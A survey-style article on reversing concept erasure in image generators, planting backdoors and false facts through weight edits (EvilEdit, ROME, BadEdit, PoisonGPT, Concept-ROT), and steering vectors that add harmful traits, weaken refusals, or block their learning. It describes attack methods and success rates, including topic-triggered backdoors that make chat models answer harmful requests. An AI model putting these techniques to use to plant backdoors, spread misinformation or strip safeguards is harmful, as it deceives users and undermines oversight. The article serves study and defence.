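Reversed training completely undid ESD on this measure. It also worked for five artistic styles. ESD lowered the average match between picture and style description from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed training raised it back to 0.217. In a timing test on one object, each method took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

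Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the concept dormant inside the model, but their experiments provide stronger evidence that erasure is easy to reverse. The paper's notation suggests that the original, unerased model supplied the predictions for the reversed training, while the text describes them as coming from the erased model. If the original supplied them, the training copied the concept back from a model that still had it, and anyone able to do that could use the original model instead.

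DreamBooth doesn't need the original model, but it trains the erased model on pictures of the concept, so it may be teaching the concept again rather than recovering it. After DreamBooth, the average style match was 0.666, three times the original model's, which looks more like imitation of the example pictures than a recovered memory. Running the same training on a model that had never learned the concept would help distinguish the two explanations.

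### Concept arithmetic

Guidance can also combine several prompts in one picture by adding the guidance difference for some and subtracting it for others. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, used this to recover erased concepts without any training. If g(c) is the guidance difference for prompt c, then for some concepts these differences add like vectors, so g(sports car) is roughly g(car) + g(fast).

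An eraser usually changes the model's response to the unwanted concept and tries to leave distant concepts alone. Suppose that in a toy model g(zebra) is (4, 1) and g(cake) is (1, 3), and an eraser sets g(zebra) to (0, 0). A request that combines the two, for a zebra-shaped cake, originally gave (5, 4). If the eraser missed that combination, then

g(zebra-shaped cake) − g(cake) = (5, 4) − (1, 3) = (4, 1)

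which is the erased zebra. If the eraser weakened the combination by a quarter, to (3.75, 3), the subtraction gives (2.75, 0). That is shorter but points in nearly the same direction, and guidance can lengthen it.

This detour is a recovery attack because it works only if the erasure was incomplete. The same is true of a variant for erasers that replace one concept with another, such as zebras with horses. If the replacement is 90% complete, g(zebra) is nine parts horse to one part zebra. Subtracting g(horse) then leaves a tenth of the original difference between zebra and horse, whereas a complete replacement would leave nothing.

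Petsiuk and Saenko also describe two of their attacks as a reversed form of Safe Latent Diffusion, a safety method that subtracts the guidance for a written list of unwanted concepts while the model runs. Adding that guidance instead truly reverses the method, and it would strengthen the listed concepts even in a model with no concepts erased. Petsiuk and Saenko applied it to models with erased concepts, which made it a recovery attack as well, because the added guidance could succeed only if the model retained some trace of the concept.

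Tests of the attacks covered 13 kinds of object and two fictional characters. The erased concepts reappeared much more often under attack than under ordinary prompting, including in cases where ordinary prompting had produced no clear example. Training one eraser for twice as long made the attacks less effective but did not stop them. In separate tests on explicit content, some models that had undergone erasure produced more of it under attack than the original model had.

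Unlike Liu and Zhang's reversed training, concept arithmetic doesn't require access to the model's weights. Users only need to be able to combine weighted prompts, which some commercial services allow. Petsiuk and Saenko argue that a defence would have to change the model's response to all concepts, not only those near the target, which conflicts with the aim of leaving everything else intact.

### What the starting noise can bring back

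In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) looked for erased concepts in the starting noise from which a model generates a picture. They took an existing picture of an erased concept, such as a church, and ran the model's generation process backwards to find starting noise that would produce that picture. They then ran the process forwards from this noise and compared the result with the original.

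The researchers tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, and the models generally reproduced the pictures well. This would prove little if the required noise never occurred in practice, so they also measured how far it was from ordinary random noise and divided that distance by the equivalent figure for pictures of unrelated subjects. A ratio of 1 means that pictures of the erased concept need noise no more unusual than pictures of unrelated subjects do, and a thorough erasure method should produce a very high ratio. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and some were below 1. For each picture in a sample, they also found at least ten distinct starting points that produced it.

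The method may partly measure how well a diffusion model can copy any picture. The researchers checked this by cutting a church picture into small squares, shuffling them and repeating the procedure. The reconstruction was poor, which suggests that the model can't reproduce just anything. However, it still looked somewhat like a church when they put the squares back in order. The procedure also requires the model's weights and a picture of the concept, so it is more useful for testing erasure than for making forbidden images.

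In November 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues described a stronger search of this kind in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. It starts from noise found in the same way and adjusts it until the erased model's predictions resemble those of the original model. The search revived the erased concept in more than half of attempts for all eight earlier erasure methods they tested. Average rates over six concepts ranged from 57.5% for AdvUnlearn, which trains against hostile prompts, to 97.3% for AEGIS, with ESD at 94.2%. The rate for their own new eraser was 43.5%, the lowest of the nine.

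These rates come from a lenient test, in which the attack made 30 pictures for each prompt and succeeded if a detector found the concept in any of them. The attack also needs the original model as a guide. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an erased concept returned after further training on unrelated data. This is a more practical concern, because a company that adapts an erased model could accidentally restore the concept.

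### Backdoors that survive erasure

All of these attacks exploit traces that the eraser happened to leave. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a trace in advance. The attacker links a meaningless trigger word to a concept and publishes the altered model. A well-intentioned user then downloads the model and erases the concept. The model no longer responds to the concept's name, but the trigger still produces the concept.

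Like ESD, the most persistent version of the backdoor trains a copy of the model against a frozen original. ESD moves the copy's prediction for "bird" away from birds, while the backdoor trains the copy's prediction for the trigger to match the original's prediction for "bird" and penalises changes to other predictions. Erasing "bird" later changes the model's response to that word and to words with similar meanings, but does not specifically target the trigger.

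The researchers tested six erasure methods on ordinary objects such as birds and ships. A classifier chose among ten kinds of object, so 10% is chance. The first two columns of results come from the version that alters the weights. The last comes from a version in which the attacker only slips mislabelled pictures into the training data:

| Erasure method | Altered weights, object's name | Altered weights, trigger | Mislabelled data, trigger |
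|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 25.7% | 94.2% | 83.8% |
| ESD | 16.3% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| MACE | 19.2% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| RECE | 11.7% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Receler | 14.1% | 34.9% | 39.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.3% | 61.6% | 28.4% |

Asking for the object by name would suggest that the erasure had mostly worked. The last three methods search for other ways to produce the concept and try to block them, but this didn't reliably help. RECE was the most vulnerable of all the methods. Receler resisted best, but in a similar test on celebrities, it reduced the model's ability to depict people it was supposed to keep from 91.6% to 67.4%, before any attack.

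In the celebrity test, the trigger worked in up to 82.5% of attempts. For explicit content, a detector found about 2 to 16 times as many exposed body parts with the weight-altering backdoor as without it, depending on the erasure method. The backdoor also survived erasure in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in FLUX, a newer generator with a different design.

An attacker has to act before the erasure. The mislabelled pictures also made up 1% of the training data, which would be a great many for a model trained on billions of pictures. A company faces much less risk if it erases concepts from a model it trained itself on trusted data than if it starts from a stranger's upload. An existing tool that monitors a model's internal activity also distinguished prompts containing the trigger from normal ones fairly well, scoring about 90%, where guessing would score 50%.

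Braun and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could apply their method. They argue for publishing it because developers can plant their own harmless backdoors and check whether a new eraser removes them.

### Misuse outside experiments

The papers on ESD, sliders, concept arithmetic and erasure backdoors report only their own experiments, and none links a real case of misuse to a reversed eraser or a slider. This is weak evidence that no such misuse has occurred, because it is seldom possible to tell from a finished picture which add-on or altered weights produced it.

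The real-world problems that Gandikota and colleagues describe in the ESD paper did not require reversing concept erasure or recovering erased concepts. People imitated living artists by naming them in prompts, and several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. The first version of the model came with a filter for explicit images, and a public tutorial explained how to turn it off. The original weights are also public, so restoring an erased copy adds little risk. Recovery adds more risk when a developer has published only the erased version, or when a company runs an erased model on its own servers and lets users combine prompts.

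## Weight edits that erase or plant an association

ESD erases a concept by training the model, while UCE, the other eraser that Liu and Zhang tried to undo, calculates new weights from a formula in less than a minute. Whoever runs UCE chooses what the model should produce in place of the unwanted concept, and the formula works just as well if that choice is harmful. Researchers have used edits of this kind to plant backdoors in image generators and false facts in language models.

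### One equation for both purposes

An image generator turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Certain weight matrices multiply these embeddings, and the rest of the model uses the results to determine what to draw. If W is one of these matrices and c is the embedding for "tulip", then Wc is the information about tulips that W passes to the rest of the model.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit these matrices. They choose a set E of inputs to change, a new output v for each of them, and a set P of inputs to preserve. Starting from the original matrix W₀, they look for the W that minimises

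(sum over E) ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + (sum over P) ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

The first sum measures how far the outputs for the edited inputs are from their new targets. The second measures how far the outputs for the preserved inputs have moved from their original values. Minimizing the two together is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to scattered points, so one matrix calculation gives the exact minimum and the model needs no further training.

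The new output is usually the original output for some other text. To erase an artist's style, the researchers give the artist's name the output for "art". To tone down explicit content, they use the output for an empty prompt. To make pictures of doctors more varied, they add adjustable amounts of attributes such as race to the output for "doctor". The editor can set those amounts to produce any mix, so the same procedure could also make every doctor look alike. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes the first sum as substituting one concept for another, which makes erasure a substitution with a neutral concept.

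For a single edit, the solution can be written as

W = W₀ + (v − W₀c)kᵀ

where k is a vector that depends on the edited and preserved inputs but not on the new output. Any input x moves by k·x times the full change. Suppose that W₀ leaves embeddings as they are, that "tulip" is (1, 1), and that the only preserved word is "bread", at (1, 0). Then k = (0, 1). An editor could send "tulip" to "flower", at (1, 0.4), or to "lighthouse", at (−1, 2):

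| Word | Original output | Tulip erased (v = flower) | Lighthouse planted (v = lighthouse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulip | (1, 1) | (1, 0.4) | (−1, 2) |
| Bread | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Daffodil | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.2) | (0, 1) |

Both edits use the same k and differ only in v. "Daffodil" was on neither list, and because its k·x is 0.5, it moves half as far as "tulip" would. Adding it to the preserved words cuts its movement from 50% to 33% of the full change. But "tulip" then moves only 83% of the way to its target, and "bread" shifts slightly, because an edit in two dimensions can't fully meet three separate constraints.

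Real embeddings have hundreds of axes, so they have more room for edits. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists from Stable Diffusion with little loss of image quality. When they erased 500, the score for how well ordinary pictures matched their captions fell from 31.3 to 21.1.

This edit is reversed by choosing a different v. Changing its sign wouldn't help, because subtracting the lighthouse update would send "tulip" to (3, 0), which has no particular meaning. Choosing v also makes the edit more flexible than steering backwards. Steering can only strengthen or weaken what a model already associates with a concept, whereas this edit connected tulips with lighthouses, which nothing in the original model did. The model must already be able to draw both things that an edit like this connects.

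### EvilEdit

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same equation to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its main test made the phrase "beautiful cat" produce a zebra. One term of the objective moves the output for the phrase to the output for "zebra". Another preserves the outputs for "beautiful" and "cat" as separate words, so that a request for an ordinary cat still produces a cat. A third penalises changes to the matrix in general.

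The edit took one second on a single graphics card, required no training data, and changed 2.2% of the weights in the part of the model that removes noise. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures with the trigger, and a classifier recognised a zebra in all of them. One earlier backdoor method had a success rate of 98.4% after training on about 636,000 captions, while another took 12 hours and had a success rate of 47.5%. The edit barely affected pictures generated from ordinary prompts. Their score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 16.16 to 16.29, and their score for matching the prompt fell from 26.33 to 26.31.

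EvilEdit's 100% score comes from a test with one trigger, one target and one sentence pattern ("a photo of a ..."), so it is probably close to a best case. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REDEditing* that swapping a single concept gives unnatural pictures in richer scenes. If the cat in "a man feeds a cat" is swapped for another animal, the man may still act as if he were feeding a cat. Their method also applies UCE's formula to related attributes, such as what each animal eats, and they report a success rate 11% higher than earlier attacks achieved. Any gain over EvilEdit must come from harder prompts than those in its own test.

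Wang's team also planted five backdoors at once, which worked 99.5% of the time, although each added backdoor made the model's ordinary pictures differ more from the original model's. Further training on unrelated pictures did not reliably remove a backdoor. The paper gives a backdoor's best success rate after such training as 90% in its introduction but 80% in its results.

EvilEdit should work on many other image generators because it changes the same matrices as UCE. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline because UCE works on any architecture with linear matrices that connect text to the image.

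### ROME and MEMIT: tools for correcting facts

A language model trained while Olaf Scholz was chancellor of Germany will still name him as chancellor after Friedrich Merz has taken over. Retraining the model to fix one fact would be far too expensive. Kevin Meng and colleagues built ROME in 2022 to find where a model stores such a fact and correct it there. Their later method, MEMIT, corrects many facts at once.

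Both methods treat certain matrices in the model as a lookup table. The activation for a subject, such as the chancellorship, is the key, which the matrix multiplies to produce a value. That value leads later layers to output the name. Meng's team first tested which layers contribute most when the model recalls a fact. They then changed a matrix there so that the same key gives a new value, while keys from ordinary text still give roughly their old values. Finding this change is again a least-squares problem, and Gandikota and colleagues show that their formula includes MEMIT's as a special case.

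With an image generator, the editor can copy the new output from another word. ROME instead searches for a value that makes the model write the desired answer. The search works the same way whether that answer is true or false.

### Planting a false fact in public

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security demonstrated that a weight edit can be misused to plant a false fact. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The edited model gave the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the Moon, but behaved as before on other topics.

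The account name was one letter short of EleutherAI's. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page stated that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood. *PoisonGPT* (2025), by the security firm Barracuda, reports that the edited model and the original differed by 0.1% on standard benchmarks. Such a small difference is unsurprising because changing one fact barely affects the score on a benchmark that covers thousands.

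### From single facts to backdoors

A backdoor is harder to plant than a false fact because the trigger has to work in any sentence, and the activation for a trigger word varies with the text around it. A single key isn't enough, so *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) put the trigger into 15 example texts and took a key from each. It also edited in the correct answers for the same texts without the trigger, to keep the model from getting worse at the task.

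The tests used GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL. In one task, which was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the trigger made both models answer "negative" in 100% of cases, as intended. Planting it took two minutes in GPT2-XL and just over six in GPT-J. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT2-XL's accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 86.1% both before and after the edit.

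Ordinary training on the same 15 examples got GPT2-XL to only 73.7% and damaged the model's ability to answer unrelated questions. Training on the full set of 67,349 reviews reached 99.3%, but it took more than two hours and also damaged that ability.

A backdoor planted by editing weights can survive the further training that users often give a model after downloading it. Li and colleagues trained the edited models on the whole clean set of reviews, and the trigger still worked every time in GPT2-XL and 89.3% of the time in GPT-J. However, both models were already old in 2024, and their tasks were mostly simple classification.

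*Concept-ROT* (2024) extends the idea from trigger words to trigger topics. The key is a direction for a whole concept, such as computer science or ancient civilisations, and is closely related to the directions researchers use for ablation and steering. The planted behaviour can also be more complex than a fixed answer. In the paper's main demonstration, chat models with safety training answered harmful questions they would normally refuse, but only when the chosen topic was present. A tester looking for odd trigger words would miss this, because every word in the prompt can be normal.

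### Misinformation and bias

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, measured how well editing plants misinformation in five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared false claims about everyday subjects with false claims that use specialist terms. For each edit they asked a direct question, a reworded one, and one that used another name for the subject. The table shows how often ROME produced the false answer in three of the models:

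| Model | Everyday claim, direct question | Everyday claim, other name | Specialist claim, direct question | Specialist claim, other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 72% | 52% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 85% | 55% | 83% | 17% |
| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 23% | 53% | 6% |

The last column matters most for judging whether a model has absorbed a claim or only learned to complete one phrase. For specialist claims, the falsehood seldom carried over to another name for the same thing, which fits what Slocum and colleagues found when they edited false claims into a model's weights. Getting a model to repeat a slogan is much easier than getting it to hold a false belief.

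The researchers also planted single stereotyped sentences. After they planted one about gender, Llama 3 gave the biased answer to the matching question 92% of the time, up from 44%. One edit about gender also raised Llama 3's bias scores on unrelated questions about race, religion and sexual orientation, which Chen and colleagues call a catastrophic effect on fairness.

That may be too strong. The unbiased answer in these tests is usually "unknown", and each edit trains the model to name a group instead of giving that answer. A model that had only become less likely to answer "unknown" would score as more biased in every category without having acquired any new prejudice, though it would still be worse to use.

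The edits hardly changed general ability. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3 scored 62.4% before editing, 61.1% after ROME planted misinformation and 59.9% after ROME corrected genuine errors. Testers therefore can't tell a malicious edit from a helpful one by measuring general ability.

### What an attacker needs

All the weight edits described here require access to the weights, so only an insider or a thief could make them to a closed model. With an open-weight model, the difficult part is getting other people to use the edited version. Once they do, a planted false fact reaches every user who asks about it, whereas a backdoor activates only if the attacker or a user writes the trigger.

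One method Chen's team tested, stating the false claim in the prompt, needs no access to the weights. It generally worked better than ROME at planting misinformation, but the attacker has to control the prompt, and the effect lasts only as long as the claim stays there.

PoisonGPT is the only one of these attacks known to have left the laboratory, and it too was a demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin call it purely educational, and Barracuda notes that it was never a commercial criminal tool. Chen and colleagues expect that people have already misused editing on open models, but cite no case. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the safety risks of model editing, points out that people can upload and download altered models without verification, so a planted fact could easily go unnoticed.

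### Finding an edit and undoing it

Benchmarks may miss an edit that is easy to see in the weights. In the toy example, the update (v − W₀c)kᵀ is a column of numbers that depends on the planted output, multiplied by a row that depends on the edited word. Anyone who has the model's weights from before and after the edit can subtract one set from the other and examine both parts.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, did this to work out which subject an edit concerned and then reconstruct the prompt behind it. They worry that if a company edits a person's private details out of a model, the difference between the two versions would reveal whose details they were. They propose hiding the subject among decoys, which protects the company's edit without weakening it. But someone who plants a false fact could presumably hide it in the same way.

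A user who downloads a suspicious model may not have the original for comparison. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) work from the edited weights alone. They trained part of a model on 600 known edits to output the planted answer when given the edited matrix. On new ROME edits, it output the planted answer 99% of the time for GPT2-XL, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5.

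To undo an edit, they split the matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each one column times one row, and order them by size. A planted fact has to overpower the original one, so it tends to end up in the largest pieces. They delete those and keep the rest:

| Model | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
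| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose how many pieces to delete for each model after seeing the results. The method does worst on Qwen2.5, one of the two newer models. On six general tests, repaired versions of Llama 3 did about as well as edited ones.

The same procedure gives a rough way to detect editing. Deleting the largest pieces changes an edited model's output more than an untouched model's, even on unrelated text. As Youssef and colleagues deleted more and more pieces, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations when edited and 1.37 when unedited. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which gave 1.84 when edited and 1.36 when unedited.

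*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) instead looks for a fixed set of weights to switch off. Removing 10% of the weights in the edited layer of GPT-2 XL reversed 83% of the ROME edits used to find that set. Removing the same set also reversed edits that had not been used to find it. The paper also reports that ROME sometimes breaks a model altogether, which makes those edits easy to notice.

Most of this work concerns edits that nobody tried to hide, and the main experiments of Youssef and colleagues test one changed fact at a time. A backdoor with many keys and added decoys would be a harder test. These methods also cannot distinguish a planted falsehood from a correction, because they respond to the shape of the change and not its content. They would therefore remove a developer's legitimate update too, and if the developer had used that update to suppress something, undoing it would be a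 recovery attack.

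## Steering vectors used to add harmful traits, and to prevent them

Unlike weight edits, which plant or correct one association at a time, a steering vector changes a model's behavior on every subject without changing its weights. Researchers often build these vectors to detect or suppress an unwanted trait, but a vector that reduces flattery when subtracted increases it when added. Temporarily adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training can also keep the model from learning that trait.

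### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, in research with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The traits include malice (labelled "evil"), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the steps that follow:

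1. A language model answers questions likely to bring out the trait, under instructions to show it.
2. It answers again under instructions to show the opposite.
3. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that didn't follow the instructions.
4. The researchers run the target model on both sets, average its activations over the words of the answers, and subtract one average from the other.

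*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same method for sycophancy and hallucination, and also discards incoherent answers. The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction, but with averages taken over users' requests instead of the model's answers.

A developer can monitor a trait by measuring the component of a model's activations along the trait's steering vector. The developer can also add the vector to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses steering to make models safer, and acknowledges that steering in the opposite direction may make them less safe.

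Harmful traits seem to be among the easier ones to induce. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the most steerable behaviours, and steering raised the hallucination score by 60 points. Steering often failed to enforce formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested adding and subtracting the same direction in a model that further training had already made misaligned. The model's misalignment score was 70.7 without steering and 79.2 with the direction added. Subtracting the direction lowered the score to about 55, which still left the model far from repaired.

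### What suppression costs

Suppressing a trait can also suppress something useful. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts from after its original training. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but they expected it to invent more facts too. They reasoned that new and invented facts are similar for a model because both lie outside what it learned before, so training it to state new facts may also make it more likely to state invented ones.

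Subtracting the hallucination vector at run time reduced hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also dropped substantially.

Steering against a harmful trait doesn't always make a model much less coherent. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three chat models without extra training. Trait scores generally fell below 6% while coherence stayed above 89%, but suppressing hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its coherence to 40%.

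### Steering that weakens refusals by accident

A steering vector can damage a model's safeguards even if nobody intended it to. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) used 100 harmful requests that their models always refused without steering. Adding a random direction raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The paper's first version reported 2% to 27%. Over all 100 requests, the average was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Nonsensical answers counted as safe, so incoherent output does not explain the increase.

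The researchers also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions, most of them meant to be interpretable. Average compliance in Llama was again 4.6%, so directions for harmless concepts such as "brand identity" were about as risky as random ones. Of the 1,000 directions, 817 made the model comply with at least one request. A high count is unsurprising, because a direction that succeeds on an average of 4.6 requests in 100 will usually succeed on at least one. Success on one request was a poor predictor of success on another, which is more troubling because it means a provider can't find the risky directions by testing each on a handful of requests.

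Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. One, a compliance vector, made models refuse fewer harmless requests, cutting Gemma 7B's refusal rate on them from 18% to 1%. The other made models write in JSON, a standard data format, and raised the share of valid JSON from Llama 2 7B from 61% to 74%. But on 400 harmful requests, the compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's from 0% to 11.5%.

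The compliance result is unsurprising because Xiong and colleagues built that vector by reversing a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. The JSON result is smaller but more worrying because a data format has no obvious connection to safety. Steering also helped an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. Against Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, about 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

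Steering can also strengthen refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering raised attack success rates by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered them by as much as 50. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less so. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that measures such side effects across nine areas of safety, calls them entanglement.

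### Why refusals weaken

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. If a model's behaviour depends on the component of an activation x along some direction w, then adding a multiple a of a steering vector v gives

w·(x + a·v) = w·x + a(w·v)

Suppose a model writes formally whenever its activation's component along w is above 2, and the component is 2.5 while it writes an email. A steering vector v for brevity has w·v = −0.4. Adding v with a scale of a = 2 lowers the component to 1.7, so the email becomes informal although nobody meant to change its tone. A vector that happens to point partly away from refusal would weaken refusal in the same way.

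In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on attack success. The smallest model showed no such relationship. But removing the overlapping part from the vectors reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models, so overlap predicts the effect well but does not explain most of it. The researchers suggest that the vectors also affect other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

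Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for the harmful part of each vector without assuming that it was the refusal direction. They searched for a direction whose removal from the steering vector restores refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the intended effect and adding few refusals of harmless ones. The table shows average attack success over three steered behaviours and seven ways of making requests:

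| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average, so most of the damage to safety could be separated from that effect. The correction also worked against attacks not used in the search. The search rewarded extra refusal, which helps explain why the Qwen models ended up safer than they started. In principle, somebody could reverse the correction by deliberately adding the direction that captures the damage, but this would offer little to anyone who can already ablate refusal.

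The results are also evidence against the idea that steering simply pushes the model along one direction. If it did, one sign of the vector should weaken refusals and the other should strengthen them. The Qwen models mostly behaved this way, but in Llama both signs made several kinds of attack more successful.

Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap with the refusal direction as an explanation for their own vectors' effects, because the harmful vectors had almost no similarity to that direction. They propose that steering disturbs how the model arrives at a refusal. This explanation fits random vectors, which rarely point close to any chosen direction.

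Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the predicted probabilities most in the first few words of the response, where a model usually begins either to apologise or to answer. Once it has begun to answer, it tends to continue. Steering also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, with about 60% crossing a boundary between the two groups. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a two-dimensional map of a much larger space, and such maps distort distances.

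These accounts are partly compatible, since any of the proposed changes in the activations could change the opening words. Refusals probably also fail for more than one reason, with almost any disturbance breaking a few and some trait vectors counteracting refusal much more strongly.

### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Preventative steering reverses the usual sign for a protective purpose. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on hotel descriptions that are accurate but gushing, and wants the model to learn the facts without the tone. The model's activations have a component of 1 along an enthusiasm direction, and the training text fits best at 3. In a simplified picture, training changes the weights until the component reaches 3, and the developer then removes whatever vector was present during training:

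| Added during training | Component at the start | Change the weights learn | Component after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | +4 | 5 |

Without steering, the weights learn the enthusiasm. With 2 added, the vector already supplies the enthusiasm in the text, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and they can still learn the facts. With 3 added, the vector supplies too much, and training pushes the weights the other way. The last row reverses the method by subtracting the vector during training. The weights compensate, and the finished model is more enthusiastic than the text it learned from.

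Grant and colleagues found evidence for this mechanism in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on malicious answers normally pushed its activations towards malice, and adding the malice vector reversed the push. The protection kept improving even at strengths where the vector made the model worse at predicting the training text, as in the row with 3 added. The vector therefore does more than remove the need for the weights to learn the trait.

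In another test, they left the vector out and forced the training signal either away from malice or towards it. Forcing it away lowered the malice score of a model trained on malicious answers from 90.0 out of 100 to 0.5. Forcing it towards malice gave a model trained on ordinary answers a score of 97.7. This reversed the defence, but crudely, because it also cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0. The mechanism does not fully explain the defence. When the researchers deleted this part of the signal during preventative steering, malice rose from 23.6 to 43.2, so some protection remained.

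### How well prevention works

After training on strongly malicious data, the Qwen model scored 91.7 for malice without the protective vector and 33.3 with it. On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. A random vector of the same size and a vector for sycophancy both barely helped, so the vector has to match the trait reasonably well.

Preventative steering also reduced malice that a model had already learned. After further training with the vector, the model's malice score was 61 points lower than after the same training without it. Inoculation prompting, a related method, adds a written instruction to show the trait during training and later removes the instruction. It prevented new malice about as well as preventative steering did, but reduced existing malice by only 0.7 points in the same test.

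Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters to test whether the protection also blocks harmless learning. The unprotected model learned to write almost entirely in capitals (99.4%), while the protected one reached 50.8%. Stronger settings brought malice as low as 2.8 but also blocked the model from learning to write in capitals.

Two experiments got conflicting results for hallucination. Grant and colleagues lowered it only from 99.3 to 86.0 in one Qwen model and from 99.2 to 98.5 in another. Chen and Arditi returned it to its original level without hurting MMLU performance. Accuracy on the new facts they trained on was 79%, compared with 37% when they subtracted the vector at run time. Their facts were true, whereas Grant and colleagues trained models on invented ones. Chen and Arditi also added the vector throughout the network instead of at a single layer. Either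 difference could explain the gap.

When Tang and colleagues applied preventative steering to three models during fine-tuning, refusals changed while MMLU scores stayed almost constant, so MMLU can fail to detect changes in safety. With the hallucination vector, attack success on HarmBench fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5 14B, although both models still hallucinated heavily. The training data had weakened refusals, so the vector may mostly have counteracted that damage. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. The larger Qwen model's HarmBench result did not change, but its compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

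*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the method can also fail in reinforcement learning, where adding a malicious trait can stop a model from learning its task at all. Presumably a model that behaves badly produces too few good answers to reward. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead discourages training from strengthening a fixed set of internal features linked to misbehaviour. This reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but misalignment returned when training went on for long enough.

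If prevention fails, steering the model afterwards only partly reverses the misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

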